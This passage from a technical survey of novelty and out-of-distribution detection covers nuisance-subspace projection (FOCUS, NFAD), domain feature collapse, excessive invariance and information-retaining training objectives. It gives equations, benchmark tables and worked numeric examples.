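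More generally, removal subtracts |δ|²cos²θ/(1+σ²) from the novelty's score and t²/(1+σ²) from the score of a normal input displaced by t along v. This widens the gap between the two scores whenever t is greater than |δ| cos θ, the novelty's displacement along v. Entanglement is therefore harmful when conditions are stable and novelties lie close to the nuisance direction. If conditions vary a lot, removal can improve the ranking despite considerable overlap.

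A plain Euclidean distance doesn't discount v, so removing v has a larger effect. The score for the novelty at 60° falls from 9 to 6.75, and the score for the normal input in harsh light falls from 100 to 0.

### Finding the directions to remove

Del Giorno, Bagnell and Hebert (2017), in *Ignoring Distractors in the Absence of Labels*, proposed an early way to find v without labelling the nuisance. Their method, FOCUS, requires several sets of normal data, such as videos of different scenes. For each direction w, it compares the variance within sets to the variance over all the data:

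$$\frac{w^{\top}C_{\text{within}}\,w}{w^{\top}C_{\text{all}}\,w}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the direction varies within every scene but doesn't distinguish one scene from another, as with flickering light. FOCUS removes such directions and keeps those with lower ratios, which describe how scenes differ.

In their worked example, the features could be the number of people in the scene, the illumination and the output of a weapon detector that never fires in training. The ratios were 0.05, 0.99 and 0, so FOCUS removes only the illumination. Ranking directions by variance alone would fail in either order, because discarding the most variable direction would remove the number of people, which varies most within scenes, and discarding the least variable would remove the weapon detector's output. Del Giorno and colleagues insist on keeping directions that never vary in training, because a change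 in one of them is a clear sign of an anomaly.

FOCUS needs many sets. With M sets, at most M − 1 directions can have a ratio between 0 and 1, and every other direction that varies gets a ratio of 1. With ten videos, FOCUS could therefore protect at most nine varying directions and would remove the rest, even if they described objects. In a test on silhouettes with artificial lighting gradients, Del Giorno and colleagues used 954 sets for 784 pixel values and removed 92 directions. A detector then found more of the sunflowers hidden among faces, but this was a single demonstration.

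Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, obtain the directions from altered copies of normal images. NFAD, short for nuisance-filtered anomaly detection, inspects industrial parts with a pretrained teacher and a student network, as STFPM does. The difference between their features at each small patch of an image is the residual, and a large residual suggests a defect. The method works in three steps:

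1. Alter each normal image in ways that leave the part itself intact. Some alterations change brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading, and others replace the background with a plain colour or noise.
2. Subtract the teacher's features of the original from those of the altered copy. The part is the same in both, so the difference is mostly due to the nuisance. Take the 16 strongest directions for lighting and the 16 strongest for background, which together form a matrix V with 32 directions out of 768.
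3. For a new image, remove these directions from every residual δ, leaving $\delta-VV^{\top}\delta$, and compute the novelty score from what remains.

This requires no defective examples or nuisance labels, and neither network needs retraining. Someone does have to know which alterations are harmless.

### Why projection works despite the overlap

Cao and colleagues measured the entanglement as the share of a residual's squared length that lies in the nuisance subspace:

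$$f=\frac{|V^{\top}\delta|^2}{|\delta|^2}.$$

For a single direction, f equals the cos²θ from the linear example. The main test dataset, AeBAD-S, contains photographs of aero-engine blades. Its 521 training images were all taken under one set of conditions, while its test images also include other backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Conditions vary little in two other datasets, MVTec-AD and VisA.

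| Share inside the nuisance subspace | AeBAD-S | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals of defective patches | 0.420 | 0.465 | 0.365 |
| Residuals of normal patches | 0.421 | 0.392 | 0.315 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.581 | 0.642 | 0.485 |
| Any residual, with a random subspace | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

On AeBAD-S, residuals from defective and normal patches overlap almost equally with the nuisance subspace. The overlap is about 0.42, ten times what a random subspace would give, and corresponds to an angle of about 50° compared with 78° by chance. The direction from the average normal residual to the average defective one overlaps even more. A residual's direction therefore can't be used to tell whether lighting or a defect caused it. Cao and colleagues found similar overlaps with other pretrained networks and with residuals that don't involve the student.

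Projection still improved detection on AeBAD-S. Image-level AUROC rose from 86.7% to 90.5% with a subspace estimated from ordinary variation within normal images, and to 91.0% with the subspace in the table. Over five training runs, the full method averaged 90.8% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs.

Suppose a normal patch has a squared residual of 10 and a defective one has 20, with 40% of each inside the nuisance subspace. Harsh light adds 12 to a normal patch's squared residual, all of it inside the subspace.

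| Patch | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 6 |
| Normal, harsh light | 22 | 6 |
| Defective | 20 | 12 |

Projection completely removes the effect of the light. It also removes a lot of the evidence of the defect, but it shrinks the normal residual by the same proportion. A defective patch therefore still has twice the residual of a normal one, and detection depends on this contrast.

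The measurements on AeBAD-S follow this pattern for backgrounds and lighting. The residuals in the table are root-mean-square lengths.

| Condition | Normal residual before | Normal residual after | Squared length removed | Defect-to-normal ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.426 | 0.331 | 40% | 2.11 | 2.01 |
| New background | 0.526 | 0.364 | 52% | 1.85 | 1.95 |
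| New lighting | 0.511 | 0.383 | 44% | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| New viewpoint | 0.467 | 0.363 | 39% | 1.91 | 1.84 |

The ratio changes by about 5% at most. Normal patches on new backgrounds had residuals 23% longer than those under training conditions before projection, and 10% longer afterwards. For new viewpoints, which none of the alterations imitates, the difference stayed at about 10%. New viewpoints also had the lowest final AUROC, 86.0%.

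The published AUROC is an average of four values, one per condition, so a change that raises all scores in a condition equally does not affect it, as in the PCIR experiments. The improvement must therefore come mainly from differences between images taken under the same condition, such as harsher light or a busier background. A factory that uses one threshold for all conditions could see a larger improvement than the published one.

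Cao and colleagues tried two ways of choosing only directions that respond strongly to the alterations and weakly to ordinary differences between normal images. Both did worse than the simple choice, with AUROCs of 89.2% and 87.4% compared with 91.0%. A likely reason is that much of the nuisance lies in directions that the content also uses, so sparing those directions leaves the nuisance in place.

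Projection is less reliable when the detector doesn't work with residuals of this kind. Cao and colleagues added it to five existing detectors and varied the number of directions. With 64 directions each for lighting and background, AUROC on AeBAD-S rose from 81.1% to 82.8% for Reverse Distillation. For PatchCore, which measures distances to stored normal patches, it fell from 68.5% to 67.7%, although 16 directions of each kind had raised it to 70.0%. For UniAD, which learns many kinds of object together, it fell from 56.0% to 51.9%. Cao and colleagues attribute this loss to UniAD having no separate nuisance subspace for each object, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The results, from August 2026, come from the method's developers, and the main test set contains only one kind of object.

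### How spatial spread helps to locate defects

Finding defective pixels is harder than finding defective images because projection can erase part of a defect from the score map. Increasing the number of directions per kind of alteration from 8 to 32 raised image AUROC from 89.8% to 91.4%, but lowered AUPRO, a measure of how well the map covers each defect, from 91.1% to 90.0%.

Position provides information that direction doesn't. A change of lighting affects most of the image, while a crack occupies a few patches. For its map of defects, NFAD uses this difference in two ways. One is to measure how widely each nuisance direction varies. Let $c_j$ be the component of a patch's features along direction j. The method computes

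$$g_j=\frac{\text{variance of the image averages of }c_j}{\text{variance of }c_j\text{ over all patches and images}}$$

on unaltered normal images. A value near 1 means that the component rises and falls over whole images, and a value near 0 means that it varies from patch to patch. NFAD leaves the most local quarter of the directions in place and removes the others.

The other way is to adjust the strength of removal to each image. If $a_p$ is the novelty score of patch p before projection and P is the number of patches, the spread of the scores is

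$$\phi=\frac{\left(\sum_p a_p\right)^2}{P\sum_p a_p^2}.$$

The spread φ is 1 if all patches have the same score. If 10 of 196 patches have equal scores and the rest score zero, it is 10/196, or about 0.05. NFAD divides φ by its median on normal training images and removes that fraction of the nuisance component, or all of it if the ratio exceeds 1. With a median of 0.5, NFAD would remove 40% of the component from an image with a spread of 0.2. NFAD therefore keeps more of a concentrated response than of a diffuse one.

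These refinements add little to plain projection. On AeBAD-S, projection raised the AUROC for individual pixels from 93.6% to 94.4%, and the two spatial rules raised it to 94.9%. Projection also raised AUPRO from 89.4% to 90.6%, but the spatial rules didn't raise it further. On MVTec-AD, the rules lowered AUPRO from 92.5% to 92.1%.

The approach also depends on defects being local. NFAD would suppress a coating fault that discolours a whole blade, because the fault would be spread out like a change of lighting. It would also partly preserve a small reflection of a lamp, which would be concentrated like a crack.

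### Why the penalty failed on coloured MNIST

The joint penalty generally improved distance-based detection in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, but not on coloured MNIST. At ρ = 0.7, for digits of new classes in a new colour, blue, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 99.5% with ordinary training, 98.5% with reweighting and 65.0% once they added the penalty. At ρ = 0.9, the figures were 99.9%, 99.0% and 92.3%.

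Zhang and Ranganath attribute the exception to the labels, which agree with the digit only 75% of the time in this data set, so each class contains both zeros and ones. A representation that records only the digit forms two clusters within each class, but the Mahalanobis distance models the class as a single normal distribution centred between the two clusters.

For example, suppose a single feature is −1 for zeros and 1 for ones, with almost no other variation. The class that is 75% zeros has its centre at −0.5, the other class has its centre at 0.5, and the variance within each class is 0.75. An ordinary zero has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.75 = 0.33 from the nearest centre. A new digit that looks like neither a zero nor a one might have a feature value of 0, which gives the same distance. If its value were −0.5, its distance would be 0, and the detector would score it as more familiar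 than an ordinary zero.

Colour can fix this by accident. If the network uses colour to classify 90% of the images in each class correctly according to their labels, the feature may follow the network's prediction instead of the digit. In that case, the class centres move to −0.8 and 0.8 and the variance falls to 0.36. A familiar image now has a squared distance of 0.11, while a new digit at 0 has 1.78. This advantage disappears when colour is removed, even though colour is irrelevant to which digit the image shows.

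The explanation fits the numbers, but Zhang and Ranganath didn't test it separately. If it is right, a score with several centres per class, like the one in SPROD, should restore detection. Other causes may contribute. The AUROC of 65.0% has an uncertainty of about 22 points, and Zhang and Ranganath mention optimisation as a possible reason for such variation between runs. The new digits were also blue, so colour could help to detect them. Zhang and Ranganath expect the penalty to do no harm when the object's features predict the label perfectly, so the exception mostly concerns data with noisy labels or classes that contain several distinct kinds of object.

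### Independence outside the training data

The independence conditions all apply to the training distribution, and none restricts how the encoder represents a new class. The wrapped sum of label and nuisance, which we used earlier to rule out the marginal penalty, was independent of the nuisance on familiar inputs, yet its representations of new inputs overlapped with those of familiar ones. The joint penalty excludes the wrapped sum, but it doesn't restrict how the encoder represents new classes either.

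To see this, let b be a feature of the object that is 1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds and 0 for boats, and let z be 1 for water and −1 for land. Consider the representation

$$r=b+(1-b^2)\,z.$$

For both kinds of bird, b² = 1, so the second term vanishes and r = b. The representation classifies every bird correctly, the joint penalty is zero, and no newly trained classifier could recover the background from it. For a boat, b = 0, so r = z. A boat on water has the same representation as a waterbird, r = 1, so no score computed from r can detect it.

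The representation r = b would give the boat a value of 0, halfway between the two kinds of bird. Both representations agree on every bird, so no loss or penalty computed on the training data can distinguish between them. The network's architecture, pretraining and optimisation determine which one it learns. The gains on empty scenery in Waterbirds suggest that real networks don't usually behave like the worst case, but the penalty doesn't rule that case out.

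The same problem arises when the nuisance takes a new value. Even if the encoder's features are independent of whether the background is land or water, a duck in a living room may not have the features of other ducks, because the encoder may contain a feature that stays at zero outdoors and becomes large indoors.

With more than two classes, one can partly check whether the independence extends to new classes by leaving a known class out of training, computing its representations and training a fresh classifier to predict the background from them. If the classifier succeeds, the independence doesn't extend even to a class that resembles the training data. If it fails, the result is encouraging for similar classes, but the independence may not extend to a boat, which differs from a left-out species of bird far more than the species differ from each other.

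## When the discarded feature was the sign of novelty

A detector that ignores backgrounds can easily miss a plastic decoy duck on a shop shelf. The decoy has the shape and colours of a duck, and the shelf is the clearest sign that the photograph doesn't show a wild bird. Ignoring the background does no harm when the photograph shows a boat on water, because water occurs throughout the training set and is no evidence of novelty.

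Suppose r(x) has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each normal with variance 1, and the decoys shift the bird feature by 0.5 and the background feature by 4. The best score using both features has an AUROC of 99.8%, while the best score using only the bird feature has 64%. This is a milder version of the linear example in the previous section, where a novelty exactly parallel to the removed direction became undetectable.

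It is less clear whether the joint penalty causes such losses in practice. As with the duck in the living room, the encoder may still respond to a setting that is neither land nor water. In Zhang and Ranganath's results on house numbers, the penalty made the softmax score much worse but the distance score perfect.

### Domain feature collapse

A network may also lose such features without any penalty. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets that cover a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. If every training image is an X-ray, being an X-ray doesn't help to distinguish one disease from another, so nothing in training encourages a classifier to encode it. One of the paper's examples is Barney, a purple cartoon character that might be classified as a dinosaur because the model ignores his colour.

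Yang and colleagues define an image's domain features $x_d$ as the smallest set of features that determines its domain $d$, and its class features $x_y$ as the smallest set that determines its class. The two sets must be independent. Broad domains have few domain features, and ImageNet has almost none. They think this is why the usual benchmarks didn't reveal the problem.

Their theorem concludes that $I(x_d;r(x))=0$, so the representation carries no information about the domain features. It rests on five premises:

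1. The representation is a deterministic function of the image.
2. It keeps all the information that the image has about the label.
3. The image consists of $x_d$ and $x_y$, and these are independent.
4. $x_y$ alone determines the label, and the domain is the same for every training image.
5. Training fully minimises the information bottleneck loss, $I(x;r)-\beta I(r;y)$.

The proof is shorter for discrete variables. Because r is a function of x, $I(x;r)$ equals the entropy H(r). If r keeps all the label information, $I(r;y)$ equals H(y), so training can reduce the loss only by reducing H(r). The lowest possible value of H(r) is then H(y), which requires r to be a function of the label. The label depends only on $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$, so r contains no information about $x_d$.

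The theorem's statement allows the label to depend on $x_d$ as well as $x_y$, but its proof doesn't. The conclusion can fail when the label depends on both. For example, let $x_d$ and $x_y$ be independent fair bits, and let the label be 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The most compact representation that keeps all the label information is the label itself, which carries 0.31 bits about $x_d$.

The result concerns only information within the training data, where every image comes from the same domain, so even with all five premises it doesn't imply that detection fails. Suppose an encoder trained on X-rays has a feature that is 0 for every X-ray and 5 for every holiday photograph. This feature is constant within the training data, so it carries no information about $x_d$ there, yet it would identify every holiday photograph. Predicting a failure requires the further assumption that the encoder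 also ignores $x_d$ outside the training domain.

### Partial loss

Real networks don't compress this completely, so Yang and colleagues turn to Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can infer one variable from limited information about it. If half the inputs come from outside the domain, any rule that uses r(x) to decide which ones do has an error rate e that satisfies

$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\;\ge\;1-I(d;r(x)).$$

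If 0.1 bits of domain information remain, the error rate is at least 32%, so a small remainder isn't enough for reliable detection. Given a detector's measured error, the inequality also gives a lower bound on the information. But, as with a weak critic, a high error rate doesn't prove that the information is missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they don't measure $I(x_d;r(x))$ directly.

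The inequality doesn't strictly extend the theorem, because it requires a mixture of inputs from inside and outside the domain, while d is constant in the theorem's training data.

### What trained networks retain

Yang and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 11 single-domain training sets, including butterflies, playing cards, satellite images, colon tissue and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes in each set as new classes within the domain, making five random choices of which classes to hold out. The out-of-domain inputs came from eight other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

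The table shows FPR@95 averaged over ten of the training sets, leaving out a set of rock photographs that Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier. The first row uses DINOv2 features without further training. The other rows use a ResNet-50 that started from standard ImageNet weights and was fine-tuned on each set.

| Detector | New classes within the domain | Out-of-domain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
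| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |

The pretrained features detect almost every out-of-domain input but miss most of the new classes within the domain. The fine-tuned network is somewhat better at detecting new classes but much worse at detecting out-of-domain inputs.

Part of this contrast could come from differences between the two networks, but Yang and colleagues also compared DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. With the same nearest-neighbour score, fine-tuning raised FPR@95 from 0.9% to 25.4% on out-of-domain data and lowered it from 79.7% to 61.9% on new classes. This is the clearest evidence that training on a narrow domain makes other domains harder to detect.

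A network can retain information about the domain even when its softmax score detects out-of-domain inputs poorly. On colon tissue, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 53.0% with the softmax score and 12.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for handwritten digits, but the results table lists 38.2% for digits and 53.0% as the average over all eight collections.) In an equal mixture of familiar and out-of-domain inputs, these rates correspond to error rates of 29% and 9%. By Fano's inequality, the softmax result shows that the network retains at least 0.13 bits about the domain, and the distance result raises this to at least 0.57 bits. The gap is wider on kidney tissue, where the FPR@95 was 76.6% with the softmax score and 3.8% with the distance. Much of the failure therefore comes from the softmax score rather than from the features.

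Two other results also count against full compression. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes an invertible network, which can be run backwards to recover the exact image. The network discards nothing until the last step, which picks out the logits, yet its ImageNet error was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% and 30.4% for two standard networks. Good classification therefore doesn't require compression. After Zhang and Ranganath reweighted Waterbirds so that the background no longer predicted the bird, decision trees could still recover the background from the features.

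The premise that class and domain features are independent is also doubtful. Texture helps to identify the type of tissue, but it also shows that the image is of tissue. A classifier that keeps only class features can therefore still respond differently to images from other domains. On the colon data, a detector using the softmax score accepted 3.3% of chest X-rays and 96.1% of texture photographs. One would expect such a difference if class features happen to separate some domains and not others, but not if the classifier had lost domain information in general.

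### Filtering by domain first

Yang and colleagues propose using both kinds of features, in two stages:

1. Compute the distance from the input to its 50th-nearest training image in the pretrained DINOv2 features. If the distance is larger than for 99% of the training images, reject the input as out-of-domain.
2. Pass the remaining inputs to an ordinary detector that uses the fine-tuned network.

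They prefer this to averaging two scores because each detector is weak where the other is strong and would make the average less accurate. With nearest neighbours in the second stage, average out-of-domain FPR@95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, while the figure for new classes within the domain barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. The filter therefore solves only the out-of-domain problem, since almost two-thirds of inputs from new classes within the domain are still accepted as familiar.

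DINOv2's pretraining data may have included images like the digits and everyday photographs, so Yang and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, which they consider new to the model. For a detector trained on colon tissue and based on clipped activations, the filter cut FPR@95 on chest X-rays from 41.0% to 0.4%.

Results were less consistent when the second stage used the Mahalanobis distance. The out-of-domain figure averaged 11.8%, but on food photographs it was 39.1%, compared with 2.3% for nearest neighbours. If the same filter rejects the same inputs, the choice of second stage shouldn't matter this much, so a difference in settings or implementation may be responsible.

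The filter also depends on clean training data. The rock set includes a picture of what appears to be a marble countertop, and outliers like this raise the distance threshold. On the rock set, the filtered nearest-neighbour detector accepted 52.5% of out-of-domain inputs. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of training images instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9%, but it also makes the detector reject a larger share of familiar images.

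A more basic limitation is the assumption that no familiar class appears in another domain. The filter could reject a duck in a living room because of the living room, which is the kind of false alarm that nuisance removal is meant to prevent. The benchmark doesn't measure these false alarms, because its familiar test images come from the same collections as its training images.

### Excessive invariance

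An attacker can exploit a discarded feature. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* uses "excessive invariance" to mean that a network's features or outputs stay the same when the content of an image changes. The paper demonstrates this with an invertible network, whose output consists of the logits and a set of remaining variables that the classifier ignores. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining variables of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the logits of the first, so any novelty score computed from the logits would be the same for it and the first image. They achieved nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting one image until its logits approximately matched those of another.

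The paper attributes the problem to the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that predicts it. A new classifier trained only on the ignored variables outperformed the original one. The paper proposes training a critic to predict the label from u(x) and training the network to make the critic fail, which forces the label information into the logits. The nuisance penalty instead removes nuisance information from the features that the classifier uses.

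To test the remedy, the researchers added one pixel to each training image, whose position revealed the digit's class, and left it out of the test images. An ordinary ResNet misclassified 74% of the test digits, the invertible network 57%, and the invertible network with the critic 35%.

Training for robustness can also make a classifier excessively invariant. Such training often aims to keep predictions the same under any perturbation smaller than some limit, so it treats every small perturbation as a nuisance. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained this way are more vulnerable to changes in content than undefended ones.

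Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a digit classifier. For 87% of test digits, the classifier is mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct prediction when each pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of this size can turn one digit into another. The researchers altered 100 digits within this limit and asked people to label the results.

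| Alterations | People chose a new label | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 37% | 60% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier failed on almost every digit that people relabelled. It had to fail on any digit the guarantee covers, because the guarantee fixes its prediction at the old label.

A better measure of what counts as a small change would avoid the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer to each other than to images with a different label, giving an image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would always classify it correctly.

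A nuisance penalty carries a similar risk if someone defines the nuisance too broadly. An inspection system trained to ignore all changes in shading, for instance, might miss a defect that resembles a shadow. However, these experiments turn one known class into another, so they don't measure how often a novelty detector would fail under attack.

### Methods that retain more information

Instead of adding a separate pretrained network, one can train a network to keep the information that a classifier would discard. In 2023, Jeong, Yu and colleagues, in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, added a second representation, u(x), to the information bottleneck:

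$$\max\;I(r;y)-\beta I(r;x)-I(u;y)+\alpha I(x;r,u).$$

The last term requires r and u together to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Because the objective also penalises label information in u, every feature that predicts the label has to go into r, and the rest of the image goes into u. The method needs no nuisance labels. In practice, a decoder reconstructs the image, a critic is trained to predict the label from u, and a discriminator pushes r and u towards independent standard normal distributions.

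Familiar images should then have moderate values of u, so a large u suggests novelty. Leaving out constants, and with the sign chosen so that higher means more novel, the score is

$$s(x)=0.95\sum_k\log p(y=k\mid x)+\tfrac12\lVert u(x)\rVert^2.$$

The sum over classes is high when the class probabilities are spread evenly. The table compares AUROC with and without the u term for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The column for ordinary training also uses the sum over classes.

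| OOD images | Ordinary training | New objective, without u | New objective, with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| LSUN | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 94% | 92% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| CelebA | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Including u helps on the first three collections but not on CIFAR-100, whose images show new objects in much the same style as CIFAR-10. One would expect this if u mostly records appearance. On house numbers, the new objective with u beats ordinary training by only 2 points, because without u it does worse than ordinary training.

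Keeping information about a nuisance doesn't always make a detector oversensitive to it. Jeong and colleagues also used a test that counts corrupted CIFAR-10 images and similar ImageNet photographs as familiar, so a detector oversensitive to their changed appearance would raise false alarms. Including u raised AUROC on this test from 75.0% to 88.9% against textures and from 79.4% to 82.7% against corrupted CIFAR-100 images. With u, AUROC averaged 87.2% over four OOD collections, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier method.

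Zhao and Cao (2023), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep a narrower kind of information. If a classifier recognises dogs by their heads, it may give high confidence to an unfamiliar object with something like a dog's head. Zhao and Cao leave this network unchanged and train a second one on the same labels, with features that must differ from those of the first. They build the second representation as a weighted average of several candidates $c_i$, with weights

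$$w_i=1-\varepsilon\,c_i^{\top}r(x),$$

so that candidates similar to the existing features count for less. The novelty score averages the two networks' class probabilities and takes the negative of the highest average. If the first network gives "dog" 98% and the second gives it 10%, the average is 54%, and the input scores as more novel than a dog that both networks recognise.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method's AUROC averaged 81.9% over eight OOD collections, compared with 78.7% for maximum softmax probability and 79.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. With a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it averaged 76.9%, against 75.2% and 73.1%. Zhao and Cao warn that the method may fail if little label-related information remains for the second network. Nothing in its training encourages either network to keep features unrelated to the label, so it also wouldn't recover the domain features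 in Yang and colleagues' theorem, which are independent of the class by definition.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *InfoBound*, use unlabelled examples to determine which differences to keep. Their training data include known classes under changed conditions as well as new classes, and an automatic procedure guesses which is which. Let $r_i$, $r_k^{\text{shift}}$ and $r_j^{\text{new}}$ be the representations of $n_1$ ordinary images, $n_2$ shifted images and $n_3$ images of new classes. One part of the loss is

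$$\frac{2}{n_1n_3}\sum_{i,j}r_i^{\top}r_j^{\text{new}}-\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{i,k}r_i^{\top}r_k^{\text{shift}}.$$

Minimising one part of the training loss moves new classes away from the known ones and brings shifted images of known classes closer to them. Another part raises the energy score of the new classes. Zhu and colleagues derive this from the aim of making predictions for new classes as uncertain as possible, which they call maximising conditional entropy.

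They justify the first part as minimising mutual information between known and new classes, but their definition doesn't support this. They convert two representations into probability vectors a and b and compute the mutual information of the table $(ab^{\top}+ba^{\top})/2$. This is zero when a and b are identical and 0.69 nats when they don't overlap, so minimising it would make new classes look like known ones. The loss itself makes them look less alike, which is reasonable for detection.

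Zhu and colleagues tested the method on multi-label image classification and object detection. They report that it balances detecting new classes and recognising known ones under changed conditions better than earlier methods. The method assumes that the shifted images in training have the same distribution as those in use, and it learns to separate only the kinds of new class that appear in its unlabelled data. If none of those examples differs from the known classes in its setting, nothing in the loss encourages the network to keep features of the setting, such as the shop shelf behind the decoy duck.
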